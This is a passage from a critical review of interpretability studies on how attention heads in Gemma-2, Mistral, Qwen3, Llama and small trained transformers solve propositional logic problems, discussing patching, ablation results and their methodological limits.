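| All except decision | −1.11 | −5.5% |

The circuit has almost no effect without the rule-locating heads (−0.97). The rule-moving heads can still attend to the question letter, where the residual stream still starts as C, but carrying that letter to the colon is evidently not enough. The later heads depend on the information that the rule-locating heads add, which is good evidence that looking up the rule is a real step in the computation.

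Without the rule-moving heads (−0.40), the model still prefers the wrong letter, but less strongly. These heads are the main route from the question to the answer, but some information about the question must reach the colon another way. The only free heads at the colon are the fact-processing and decision heads, so at least one of them probably attends to the question letter directly.

**Without the fact-processing heads (0.17)**, the model slightly prefers the correct letter on average. Removing this family does the least damage, even though the frozen heads still supply information suited to the E prompt, where the relevant fact is that D is true.

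The choice of letters probably explains this. The test compares A with D, and both are true. Once the model has found the rule "A or B implies C", it can rank A above D without using the facts. It needs the facts to choose between A and B, but this ratio leaves out B. A circuit that found the right rule and then chose between A and B at random could still do well on the test.

The 94% therefore mainly reflects finding the right rule, and doesn't establish that the 13 heads are enough to choose the right premise within that rule. Freezing the other heads at their values from the swapped-facts prompt and comparing A with B could test this. So far, the evidence that the circuit uses truth values comes from patching its parts, not from testing whether the whole circuit is sufficient.

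**Without the decision heads (−1.11)**, the result is slightly worse than with no circuit. The other 11 heads can find the rule and the fact, but they seem to have little effect on the output without the decision heads. This fits a sequence in which the decision heads come last and use the other heads' output to produce the answer. The extra −0.11 suggests that the other heads shift the output slightly towards D on their own, though a difference this small may be noise.

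The researchers used 60 samples in most experiments and repeated some of them to check the results. This is more than enough to distinguish 0.94 from −0.97, but small differences between families are less reliable. Averages can also hide variation between prompts. For example, the circuit without its fact-processing heads might work on some prompts and fail on others.

The MLPs were never frozen, so "thirteen heads" means 13 heads plus every MLP in the model. The frozen heads also still supplied any information the two prompts share, so a model with only those 13 heads might not be able to solve the problem.

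### What the model works out before the question

*A Implies B* describes Gemma-2-9B's method as lazy reasoning, meaning the main circuit becomes active only after the model reaches the question. This would make sense for a model that processes text from left to right, since the text before the question doesn't show which rule will be needed. If the model computed both conclusions beforehand, one would go unused.

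However, changing the question is poor evidence for laziness, because it can't detect computation that happens before the question. If Gemma-2-9B worked out that C and E are both true while reading the facts, that computation would be identical in the two prompts and patching would miss it. In a later study, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) note the same limitation in one of their own experiments. They changed a fact that came after the logical expression, so patching the expression could have no effect.

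Earlier layers almost certainly do some of the processing. Head (19,11) attends to the C at the end of "A or B implies C", but the question already contains the letter C, so this step helps only if the head retrieves something about A and B. An earlier head must have moved that information to the C. Similarly, the fact-processing heads can respond to truth values through their keys only if earlier layers have combined "A" with "true" in some form.

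All 13 heads are in layers 19 to 30, so the model has many earlier layers in which to put the rules and facts into the form that the circuit uses. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't trace this step. They define a reasoning circuit narrowly, as components that respond to the question and influence the answer. This definition excludes earlier heads, even if they help process the rules.

Another limitation is that the four families and the sufficiency ratios describe only the first letter of the proof. After writing "A", the model still has to state the rule and give the value of C. The researchers report that Gemma-2-9B reuses some of its sub-circuits in later parts of the argument. Chen and colleagues also object that the study covers only one operator structure and one-hop problems. Testing longer chains would show whether the rule-locating heads can start again from an intermediate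 conclusion, when the letter they need is no longer in the question.

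## The same propositional problem in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-27B and small trained models

The circuit in Gemma-2-9B could be an accident of how Google trained that one model. *A Implies B* therefore repeats the experiments on Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and on the larger Gemma-2-27B. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) first released the work as *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems*, which also covered small transformers trained only on this kind of problem. All three pretrained models have heads that fit the same four families, though there is less evidence for Gemma-2-27B. The small transformers seem to solve the problem in a different order.

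### Mistral-7B

Hong and colleagues gave Mistral-7B six solved examples, two more than they gave Gemma-2-9B, and tested it on 400 problems. It got 96% right when the question was about "D implies E" and 70% right when the question was about "A or B implies C".

The gap suggests that Mistral goes wrong mainly in choosing between premises. A question about E requires only finding the rule, because D is its only premise, while a question about C also requires choosing between A and B. If Mistral finds the right rule 96% of the time in both cases, it then picks the right premise for C about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

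| Family | Heads | What the heads attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | (9,25), (9,26), (12,9), (14,24), (14,26) | (12,9) puts 93% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule |
| Rule-moving | (13,11), (13,22), (15,8) | (13,11) puts 54% on the question letter and about 5% on the next-highest token |
| Fact-processing | (14,26), (16,12), (16,14) | The facts, with less attention on false ones |
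| Decision | (17,25), (19,8), (19,9), (19,16) | The right letter, most cleanly in (19,8) |

Head (14,26) appears twice because it has one function at the question letter and another at the final colon. Counting it once leaves 14 distinct heads out of 1,024.

The fact-processing heads favour the correct fact on only some prompts. This fits Mistral's weakness on "or" questions, but Hong and colleagues didn't check whether the heads attend to the wrong fact on the problems Mistral fails. As with Gemma-2-9B, they measured the decision heads' attention only on problems the model got right.

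Among the rule-moving heads, (15,8) carries information only when the question is about the one-premise rule. On an "or" question, the remaining two are both in layer 13, too early to pass on information from the rule-locating heads in layer 14. Head (14,24) may get around this, because it also looks up the rule directly from the colon. Hong and colleagues do not determine its exact function.

In Mistral-7B, four neighbouring heads share each set of keys and values, and they may do similar work. If researchers corrupt only one of them, the other three can preserve the answer, so the patch seems to have no effect. Hong and colleagues therefore also patched all four at once. This revealed a group in layer 9, heads 24 to 27. Heads 25 and 26 had scored only slightly above zero individually, but the team added them to the circuit after inspecting their attention patterns.

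The sufficiency test uses the same scale as for Gemma-2-9B, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Heads free to respond | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| All except rule-locating | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| All except fact-processing | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| All except decision | −0.89 | −1.11 |

Mistral and Gemma differ most when the rule-moving heads are missing, which leaves Mistral's circuit with almost no effect while Gemma's keeps some. Two of Gemma's fact-processing heads, (24,5) and (25,7), also attend to the question letter, which gives the information a second route to the colon. The tests also differed, which may explain part of the gap. In Gemma, the researchers freed every head at all positions from the question letter to the colon. In Mistral, they freed most heads only at the one position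 where each seemed to act, which leaves fewer routes open.

The score of 0.98 is also slightly inflated. Hong and colleagues freed head (14,24) at a second position partly because this improved the score, so they fitted the circuit to the same measure they used to evaluate it. As with Gemma-2-9B, we also learn little from the score about how the circuit chooses between A and B.

The list of 14 heads is also incomplete. In a test that swapped the order of the two rules and patched only the keys, the three largest effects came from the keys of the rule-locating heads, as predicted, but the keys of heads 20 to 23 in layer 15 also mattered. The main search missed these heads because they look up the rule less accurately and had barely responded when the question changed.

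### Gemma-2-27B and the words "and" and "or"

Unlike Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B had to solve problems with "and" as well as "or". The current paper's main text gives the model's accuracy as 86%, while an appendix calls it nearly perfect. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the problem, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

To find heads that respond to the operator, Hong and colleagues made one premise true and the other false, always asked about the two-premise rule, and swapped "or" with "and". With A true and B false, this changes the first letter of the proof from A to B. They then patched each head's output from the question onwards and measured the model's preference between A and B. Swapping the operator tests how the model uses the facts better than changing the question does, because A and B belong to the same rule.

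Many of the heads with an effect were mover or decision heads. Two others, (23,13) and (23,31), attend to the rule in question, specifically to its "and" or "or". In path patching, these logical-operator heads had the strongest direct effect on the decision heads. Two earlier heads, (20,16) and (22,13), feed into them and also attend to the operator. They don't reliably attend to the right fact, so Hong and colleagues suspect they mainly pass on which operator the rule contains.

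The operator plausibly determines which truth value the model searches for, a true premise for "or" and a false one for "and". The experiment doesn't establish this, because it shows that information about the operator reaches the decision heads through (23,13) and (23,31), but not how the model combines it with the truth values. The evidence on attention also consists of typical examples, since the researchers found these patterns hard to summarise in averages.

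Several fact-processing heads in Gemma-2-27B affect the output directly, while those in Gemma-2-9B work mostly through the decision heads. Hong and colleagues describe the larger circuit as more parallel. This difference may be due to the larger model's size or to the harder problem it was given. Running both models on the "or" version alone would separate the two explanations.

Limited computing power made the study of Gemma-2-27B less thorough. The paper doesn't report a sufficiency ratio for this model, so it is unclear how much of the model's behaviour the identified heads account for. It also doesn't report the swaps of rule order and truth values for this model. (One figure caption labels a truth-value experiment as Gemma-2-27B, but the accompanying text describes Gemma-2-9B.) The same constraint left open whether head (27,15) in the 9B model carries truth values from earlier heads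 to the colon. Hong and colleagues also say that testing longer chains of rules would need more computing resources.

### Using the same heads later in the proof

After writing "A is true", the model has to produce the rule, "A or B implies C". Hong and colleagues repeated the patching at this point in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The question in the comparison prompt was about E, and the prompt already contained "D is true", so the next step was "D implies E". The rule-locating and decision heads mattered again in both models.

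In Gemma-2-9B, the rule-locating heads now had an effect at two positions, the question letter and the first letter of the written fact. This suggests that the heads can find a rule from either its conclusion C or its premise A. The result also fits a simpler description, in which the heads find earlier occurrences of whatever letter they are at, since the rule contains both letters.

Stating the rule is easier than choosing the first letter, because the written fact already narrows down the rule. The reuse is therefore good evidence that these heads aren't tied to one position in the text, but weaker evidence that they could carry out a second inference, since the model is still working with the same rule.

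### Transformers trained only on this problem

The small transformers have three layers with three heads each and no MLPs. Hong and colleagues trained them on 2 million problems with longer chains of rules. In one example, K implies D, V implies E, and A follows if either D or E is true. A separate chain leads from P through T to S. K and P are true, and V is false. The proof should begin with K if the question is about A, and with P if it is about S. The three-layer, three-head design was the smallest to get every token of the proof right on 100% of new problems. Training sometimes failed for versions with two heads per layer, but when it succeeded, their accuracy usually exceeded 97%.

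The model first determines which chain the question is about. At the question letter, the second layer writes a signal whose sign differs between the simple chain (P, T, S) and the chain with the operator. For the simple chain, the third layer puts over 90% of its attention on the question letter, where the answer is already available. A linear classifier trained on the second layer's output recovered that answer more than 97% of the time.

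Hong and colleagues tested the signal by averaging the second layer's output over 1,000 questions about the simple chain. When they subtracted this average on new questions of the same kind, the model consistently gave the right first letter for the operator chain. Adding it on questions about the operator chain moved over 95% of the third layer's attention to the question letter, but more than 90% of the time the model then failed to give the simple chain's answer. The signal evidently controls where the third layer attends, but in this case the question letter's position didn't contain the answer.

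For the operator chain, the first two layers produce only a partial answer. A classifier predicting the first letter of the proof from the second layer always chose a true letter for "or" and a false letter for "and", but not necessarily one from the right chain. In the example, it might choose K or P. Two heads in the third layer identify K and V as the start of the relevant chain, and of these only K has the right truth value.

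This reverses the order in the pretrained models, which find the rule and then use it to select a fact. The small model narrows down the letters first by truth value and then by rule, and its third layer does several steps at once. Replacing the second layer's output with that from a prompt with the opposite operator cut accuracy from 100% to about 71%, which supports this account. But Hong and colleagues say they haven't fully validated the final matching step. The small models also differ from Mistral and Gemma in their size, their lack of MLPs and the length of their problems, so pretraining may not be the cause of the difference.

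### Lazy reasoning

Hong and colleagues call the pretrained models lazy because they seem to do little processing before the question appears. They call the small transformers non-lazy because a classifier can already read a partial answer in the second layer. This comparison confuses early positions in the prompt with early layers. The classifier read the partial answer at the position where the proof begins, which comes after the question, so the result doesn't show whether the small transformers did the work while reading the facts.

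The second of three layers isn't especially early, since Mistral's last decision heads are in layer 19 of 32, which is slightly earlier as a share of the model's depth.

The small model apparently doesn't compute both chains' answers in full and then select one. When the question was about the operator chain, classifiers could recover the simple chain's answer at most 32.7% of the time, at any layer and any position from the question onwards.

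There is some evidence that the pretrained models are lazy, meaning that they do the inference only after the question. In Mistral, changing the truth values behind the fact-processing heads' keys shifts the first letter, so the model still uses individual facts after the question. But it could have computed earlier that C is true and not used that result to choose A. Training a classifier on the activations at the last fact, before the question, would show whether they already encode the value of C. Patching that information would show whether the model uses it.

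### How similar the circuits are

*A Implies B* describes the mechanisms in the three pretrained models as analogous but not identical. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no rigorous way to measure the similarity of circuits in different models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components can correspond: in their function, their position, their relations to other components, when they develop during training, and where they lie in the model's weight space.

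The circuits in the three models are most alike in function. Their depths match only loosely: the circuit spans roughly 28% to 59% of the way through Mistral-7B and 45% to 71% of the way through Gemma-2-9B. The connections between families of heads differ in Gemma-2-27B, where some fact-processing heads bypass the decision heads. The study provides no evidence about training or weight space.

Even the functional match depends partly on judgement, because the researchers sorted heads largely by their attention patterns. Mistral's head (17,25) attends mostly to the facts, as a fact-processing head does, but they classed it as a decision head because it didn't depend directly on the truth values. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used a stricter method on a different task. It defined one type of head by a numerical threshold, applied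 the same threshold to four more model families, and compared the effect of removing those heads with that of removing random ones. The results held in all four families. A similar test would greatly strengthen the case for the families of heads in the logic problem.

Earlier work gives some reason to expect different heads to perform the same functions. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the overall method for the name task stayed the same. Larger models used a similar method, although their circuits had more components. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks allow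 a wider range of methods, and that they studied only one family of models.

Merullo and colleagues asked whether one model reuses its heads across tasks. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for naming a person and for naming an object's colour shared 25 of the 32 heads that appeared in either. This overlap shrank in larger models. Of the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, though many of these heads still worked as mover heads. The GPT-2 results therefore did not guarantee that a 9-billion-parameter model would reuse a head within a proof.

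Overlap figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of one task within the same model and found that, on average, they shared only 30% to 66% of their most important connections. Trott found variation even between copies of the same Pythia model that differed only in their random starting weights. Heads that attend to the previous token developed at similar times in all of them, but their positions were less consistent.

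More recently, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuit findings carry over between models in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*. They trained a mapping from the components of a small model to those of a larger one, then used it to predict circuits for tasks not used in training. From Llama-3 1B to 3B, the predicted circuits had an average faithfulness of 0.44, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model and 0.25 for a random mapping. The method worked less well on Qwen2.5 and when the models differed more in size. The study's six tasks did not include a logic problem like this one.

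*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) questions the importance of model size by comparing Pythia, which gives every head its own keys and values, with Qwen2.5, which shares them between heads. To do 80% of the possible damage on the name task, Venkatesh had to remove two to five heads in Pythia but only one in Qwen2.5, whatever the model's size. The count probably exaggerates the difference, because removing one shared set of values in Qwen2.5 affects six or seven heads at once. The two families also had different training data.

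Hong and colleagues suggest that a model's size may predict its abilities better than its family does, given how much Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B have in common. Both models also share keys and values between heads, as does Gemma-2-27B. Testing a pretrained model of similar size without this feature would show whether the resemblance depends on it.

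## Eleven propositional rules in Qwen3, Llama and Mistral

*A Implies B* sorted attention heads into four families using a single template. Chen and colleagues ask more broadly in which layers, and at which tokens, a model handles each part of many different logic problems. They report four patterns that recur in four models, and conclude that the models organise the computation in the same way. The evidence is fairly good for Alibaba's two Qwen3 models but weaker for Llama and Mistral, partly because they get so many problems wrong. Some of the patterns would also probably appear in any transformer that could do the task.

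### The problems

Each prompt in the data set, PropLogic-MI, consists of some facts, a logical expression and a query. The model has to answer "True" or "False" at once, without writing any intermediate steps. A typical problem is:

> A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is

A is true and B is false, so "not A" is false and "not B" is true. An "or" statement needs only one true part, so C is true. In the corrupted version of this prompt, B is true, so both parts are false and the answer changes to "False".

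The data set has 20,000 such pairs, of which 9,523 need one hop and 10,477 need two. In the two-hop problem "A is True, B is A and True, C is False, B and C is", the model must first infer that B is true and then combine B with C to get "False". Chen and colleagues wrote every problem twice, once with the facts before the expression and once with the facts after it. They tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct.

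The eleven rules are laws of Boolean algebra. The example above illustrates one of De Morgan's laws, which says that "not A or not B" is equivalent to "not (A and B)". However, the model doesn't need the law to solve the problem, since it can look up the two truth values and apply the operators as written. The rules are really eleven kinds of expression to evaluate, and they differ a lot in what they require:

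| What the expression's value depends on | Rules | Qwen3-14B, facts first | Qwen3-14B, expression first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it is always the same | Contradiction ("A and not A") | 54% | 48% |
| | Domination ("A or True") | 89% | 50% |
| | Excluded middle ("A or not A") | 86% | 51% |
| One fact | Identity ("A and True") | 97% | 77% |
| | Idempotence ("A and A") | 86% | 77% |
| | Double negation | 87% | 70% |
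| | Absorption ("A and (A or B)") | 95% | 85% |
| Several facts | Commutativity | 98% | 94% |
| | Associativity | 99% | 76% |
| | Distributivity | 72% | 89% |
| | De Morgan | 100% | 100% |

When the expression comes first, Qwen3-14B performs at about chance on exactly the three rules whose expressions have a constant value. This is odd, because nearly all of these are two-hop problems with an easy shortcut. The last step combines the constant with another fact, using "and" or "or". Chen and colleagues needed pairs in which changing a fact changes the answer, which is possible here only if the answer equals the other fact's value. A model could therefore ignore the rule and copy that value. Qwen3-14B evidently doesn't do this consistently, and it doesn't reliably compute the constant either.

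### Measuring the effect of an intervention

Chen and colleagues score the model by its probability difference, which compares only the words "True" and "False":

$$PD = P(\text{correct}) - P(\text{wrong}) .$$

The effect of an intervention, dPD, is PD with the intervention minus PD without it. PD ranges from −1 to 1 and equals $\tanh(\delta/2)$, where $\delta$ is the logit difference between the two answers.

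Like other measures based on probabilities, PD is insensitive when the model is very confident. It falls by only about 0.01 when the logit difference drops from 8 to 5, but by 1.27 when it drops from 1.5 to −1.5. Comparing the size of an effect in a confident model with its size in an unsure one is therefore risky. Chen and colleagues mostly compare the order in which effects appear across the layers, which is safer.

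### Facts early, expressions later

To find out when each part of the prompt matters, the researchers divided it into three blocks (facts, expression and query) and ablated one block at a time in each layer. They replaced the layer's output at every token in the block with its average output over the whole prompt:

$$\tilde{m}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} m_j .$$

Here $m_j$ is the layer's output at token $j$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. They did this for the MLPs, for attention, and for both together. The outputs of earlier layers remain in the residual stream, so a fall in PD means the model depended on what this layer adds at those tokens.

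In Qwen3-8B, ablation does the most damage in the early layers for the facts, the middle layers for the expression, and the late layers for the query. Two-hop problems show the same order, with the later processing spread over more layers. The other three models also show this order, although Llama and Mistral process facts and expressions in earlier layers than Qwen3 and depend more on the query.

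The query almost inevitably becomes important in the late layers. A transformer predicts the next word from the last token, so information from the other tokens has to reach it by the final layer. Ablating the facts in the final layer cannot change the answer, because no later layer could carry the change to the last token.

The facts matter in earlier layers than the expression even when the expression comes first in the prompt, which suggests that the model isn't simply working through the text from left to right. Putting the expression first does bring the stages closer together, with the peak for the facts one or two layers later and the peaks for the expression and the query a few layers earlier. The facts may matter earlier because they need little preparation, since the word "True" already states the value, whereas evaluating an expression requires values that the model has to look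 up.

Reordering the prompt probably doesn't test the query's role. Chen and colleagues describe the control as placing the query before the facts, but they find that patching the query's last token changes the answer in this order. This patch could not change the answer if the query came first, because the clean and corrupted prompts would be identical up to that token. The query must therefore end after the facts in both orders.

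### Tokens that close a segment

Ablating whole blocks doesn't show which tokens carry the information, so Chen and colleagues used denoising on the residual stream, one token and one layer at a time.

In the example, the two prompts differ only in the truth value of B. In Qwen3-8B, patching does most to restore the right answer at the truth value in the early layers, at the closing parenthesis of the expression in the middle layers, and at the final "is" in the late layers. The researchers call these boundary tokens because each closes a segment of the prompt. Patching the operators and most other tokens has little effect.

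Two of these three results follow from the experiment's design. Patching the truth value before the first layer is the same as correcting the prompt, so it must restore the answer completely. The token from which the model predicts must also contain the answer by the last layer.

The result for the closing parenthesis indicates that the model routes at least some of the information through the end of the expression, where the whole expression is first available, although it could have sent the truth values straight from the facts to the query. Some processing therefore happens before the query, unlike the lazy reasoning that *A Implies B* describes. But the query is easy to predict here because the prompt has just defined C.

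Averaging may make the information look more concentrated than it is. Each category's score is the mean over its tokens, which stops large categories from dominating. But an expression has only one last token, so that token's effect is undiluted, while a single influential token in a category of five has its effect divided by five. Reporting the largest effect in each category alongside the mean would show how much this matters.

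All four models use the boundary tokens, but the truth values have the strongest influence in Qwen3, and the query becomes dominant earliest in Llama. When the expression comes first, patching its tokens has no effect, again because the text is identical up to that point. The truth values and the end of the query still have the most influence.

### Returning to the facts

Chen and colleagues find that the original fact tokens stay influential even after the model has passed the facts on to the expression, and call this fact retrospection. They distinguish a lookup in the middle layers from continued access in the late layers.

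During the lookup, the influence of the truth value declines while that of tokens mentioning the fact's variable rises. The researchers interpret this to mean that heads at a mention of the variable attend to its truth value and copy it there. The effect is clearest on two-hop problems with the expression first. Patching the variable mentions in Qwen3-14B raised PD by up to about 0.41, more than patching the truth values did in the same layers. The peak was about 0.15 in Qwen3-8B and lower in Llama and Mistral.

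This account is plausible and fits how attention works, but patching the residual stream shows only where the information is. Confirming that particular heads copy the value would require patching the connection between the two tokens.

The evidence for continued access is more direct, because patching a truth value in a late layer can affect the answer only if a head in that layer or a later one still reads from that token. Late use of facts also increased with problem difficulty. The correlation was moderate (mean r = 0.449, p = 0.0004) and accounts for about 20% of the variation.

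However, a model that uses a fact in a late layer may be using it for the first time rather than returning to it. In "A is True, B is A and True, C is False, B and C is", for example, the model doesn't need the value of C until the last step. Two-hop problems always contain a fact like this, so they could show more late use even if the model never used any fact twice. Patching C separately from A would distinguish the two explanations.

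Two-hop problems are also not always harder than one-hop problems. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B solved 87.6% of two-hop problems and 86.4% of one-hop problems. Qwen3-14B did worse on two-hop problems, as expected, solving 82.7% of them and 92.6% of one-hop problems.

### Sorting heads into three roles

Chen and colleagues then looked for the heads behind these patterns. They mean-ablated each head in turn, kept those whose removal reduced PD most (including the top heads in every layer), and sorted these by where they attend:

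- Splitting heads attend to tokens that separate segments, such as commas.
- Transmission heads move information within a segment, mostly towards its end.
- Fact-retrieval heads attend to the truth values in the facts.

The sorting uses six statistics. These are the head's focus on facts ($f$), on boundary tokens ($b$) and on its own clause ($i$), the weight on its most attended token ($t$), the spread of its attention ($e$), and how stable the pattern is across two halves of the data ($s$). After standardising them, the researchers compute a score for each role. For fact retrieval it is

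$$f + 0.20\,t + 0.08\,s - (0.20\,i + 0.15\,b + 0.10\,e) .$$

The other two scores have the same form, with $b$ leading for splitting and $i$ for transmission. Each head gets the role with the highest score.

| Model | Heads with facts first (splitting / transmission / fact retrieval) | Heads with expression first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66 / 129 / 175 | 116 / 114 / 167 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87 / 169 / 217 | 170 / 142 / 200 |
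| Llama-3.1-8B | 119 / 106 / 98 | 139 / 146 / 92 |
| Mistral-7B | 118 / 99 / 97 | 123 / 109 / 75 |

Chen and colleagues point out that all three roles appear in every model and both orders. This is unsurprising given the procedure. It has no category for heads that fit none of the roles, so every selected head receives one of the three labels. Standardising the statistics also puts the three scores on similar scales, so in any model each label is likely to go to some heads.

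The roles also overlap, which the labels do not show. An earlier version of the paper describes the classes as idealised and notes that single heads often show several of these patterns at once. It lists patterns outside the three roles too, such as heads that always attend to the first token.

The selected heads make up about a third of the heads in each model, compared with 2% for the circuit in Gemma-2-9B. This difference reflects the two studies' aims, as Chen and colleagues want to characterise the heads that contribute and do not test whether a small set of them is sufficient.

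### Removing the heads

To check the roles, the researchers ablated the top heads for each role on new prompts and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. The results differ sharply between model families.

In both Qwen3 models, removing the heads that play any one role severely reduces performance, while removing a moderate number of random heads leaves it close to normal.

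In Llama, the ablations barely distinguish the roles. Accuracy starts at 60.2% in one setting and 69.2% in the other, and falls to about 55.2% or 58.4% whichever role the researchers remove. This is probably because the ablated model gives the same answer to every prompt, which is correct for a little over half of them. If so, we can learn little from these results about what each group of heads does.

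When a model's accuracy is already low, an ablation has little room to reduce it further. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes this problem for counting in long texts, where accuracy before ablation was only 13% to 29%. On a true/false task, the problem arises when accuracy starts near 50%, the level expected from guessing.

Llama's heads can be easier to tell apart on a task it does well. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and performance fell by about 41%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. The weak separation on PropLogic-MI may therefore reflect Llama's poor performance on these problems more than a general property of the model.

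In Mistral, removing the selected heads greatly reduces accuracy, but removing random heads also reduces it substantially, even though the random heads come from outside the selected pool and the researchers had therefore judged them less important. Removing many heads at once may disrupt Mistral's processing in general. If so, the fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the selected heads have a special role in logic.

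Even the clean result in Qwen3 is better evidence that the selected heads matter than that their labels are correct. Chen and colleagues chose the heads because removing them hurt performance, so removing them should do more damage than removing heads that failed the selection. To test the roles, one would compare equally important heads that attend to different things and predict a different kind of error for each role. For example, removing fact-retrieval heads should make the model insensitive to changes in the facts, but it might still respond to a change from "and" to "or".

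The ablations support a shared mechanism in only one of the three model families. Chen and colleagues conclude that all three families have the roles but differ in how sharp the ablation results are. But the classifier would have found the roles regardless, so only the ablations could have counted against a shared mechanism.

Research on another task suggests that important heads need not correspond between models. *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* ablated heads that retrieve facts from company filings in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the heads for one task usually harmed the other tasks in the same model, but the damage from removing a task's heads in one model poorly predicted the damage in another (R² between 0.02 and 0.15). Chen and colleagues claim only that the overall organisation is shared, so different heads could still produce the same stages. The evidence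 for this claim is the order of the stages and the route through the closing parenthesis, which recur more consistently than the ablation results.

### Which pairs enter the analysis

Chen and colleagues restrict these analyses to pairs in which the model answers both prompts correctly. The restriction makes sense because patching needs a correct answer to restore, but it means the samples differ greatly between models.

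| Model | Clean prompt right (facts first / expression first) | Both prompts right | Pairs available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% / 74.2% | 75.4% / 53.9% | 15,087 / 10,778 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% / 74.4% | 76.6% / 52.8% | 15,310 / 10,562 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% / 60.3% | 38.4% / 37.0% | 7,674 / 7,403 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% / 66.7% | 35.1% / 40.0% | 7,022 / 7,995 |

The filter apparently did not apply to the accuracy tests after head ablation. If it had, Llama's accuracy would have started at 100% instead of 60.2% or 69.2%.

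A model that guessed independently on each prompt, with no preference for either answer, would get both prompts in a pair right 25% of the time. Llama and Mistral score only 10 to 15 points higher. If Llama solves some pairs and guesses this way on the rest, it would have to solve about 18% of the pairs and guess another 20% correctly to reach 38.4% with the facts first. More than half of the pairs in its sample would then be lucky guesses. For Mistral, the share would be about 62%.

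Models may not guess this way, though. A model that always answered "True" would get exactly one prompt right in every pair, because the two answers are opposites, so none of its pairs would enter the sample. The number of pairs with two wrong answers can help distinguish these cases. If a model guesses independently on each prompt, two wrong answers are as likely as two right ones, even if it favours one of the words.

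For Qwen3 the paper gives enough figures to calculate this number. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B got 86.98% of the clean prompts right, 88.17% of the corrupted prompts, and both in 75.44% of pairs. The share with two wrong answers is therefore

$$75.44 + 100 - 86.98 - 88.17 = 0.29\% .$$

It is 0.5% or less for both Qwen3 models in both orders, so few of their samples can be lucky guesses of this kind. When Qwen3 fails, it almost always gives the same answer to both prompts.

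The paper reports Llama's and Mistral's accuracy only on the clean prompts. If Llama did about as well on the corrupted ones, it would have got both prompts wrong in roughly 11% of the pairs that put the facts first. Lucky guesses would then account for a little over a quarter of its sample. That could blur the averages, and might partly explain why the patterns are more diffuse in Llama than in Qwen3.

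The filter also changes the mix of problems. Qwen3-14B is near chance on contradiction, domination and excluded middle when the expression comes first, so at most about half of those pairs can enter its sample, while nearly all the De Morgan pairs can. Each model has its own sample, so a difference between two models may come from the problems they solved. Comparing the models only on pairs that all four answer correctly would rule this out, but that set would be smaller and probably easier.

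Chen and colleagues limit their claim of a shared mechanism to successful reasoning and don't address how the models fail. The pairs in which Qwen3 answers only one of the two versions correctly would be useful for studying these failures. Qwen3 gives the same answer in both versions even though a fact has changed, so patching could show whether the new value never reaches the expression or reaches it and has no effect.

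## Deductive steps in written chains of thought

Chen and colleagues made their models answer "True" or "False" immediately, and most of Hong and colleagues' findings concern the first letter of a proof. But people usually let a model write out its steps before it answers, so it can read each step back when it chooses the next one. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in a study first released as *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, traced the heads behind the individual steps of a written deduction. Removing about 3% of the heads ruined the deductions of all four models they tested. It also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, so these heads probably do something broader than logic.

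Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch to decide whether an implication follows from five others. For example, a model might be given K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B and D → E and asked whether A → E follows. A model trained to write out the chain (A → B, B → C and so on) needed only two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. After writing B, the model finds the rule that starts with B and copies that rule's conclusion, much like an induction head. Models trained without written steps failed to learn the task unless they could exploit biases in the data.

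In Maltoni and Ferrara's examples, only one rule starts with each letter, so the model never has to choose between rules. Nguyen and colleagues used problems that require this choice.

### The symbolic format

The prompts follow a format called Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought, which the same team introduced in Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*. Every rule and fact gets a numbered tag, and the model keeps a running list of what it knows, the knowledge base or KB. Here is a small invented problem in this format:

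- Rule1: If N then L
- Rule2: If P then I
- Rule3: If L then J
- Rule4: If L, I then G
- Rule5: N is true
- Rule6: P is true
- Question: truth value of G?

One can draw the problem as an inference graph, with an arrow from N to L, one from P to I, one from L to J, and a joint arrow from L and I to G. Solving it means finding a way through the graph from the known facts to G. After a few solved examples, the model should write something like this, where F stands for the act of inferring:

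```
KB = {N, P}
=> F(KB['N'], Rule1) => 'L'
KB = {N, P, L}
=> F(KB['P'], Rule2) => 'I'
KB = {N, P, L, I}
=> F(KB['L'], Rule3) => 'J'
KB = {N, P, L, I, J}
=> F(KB['L', 'I'], Rule4) => 'G'
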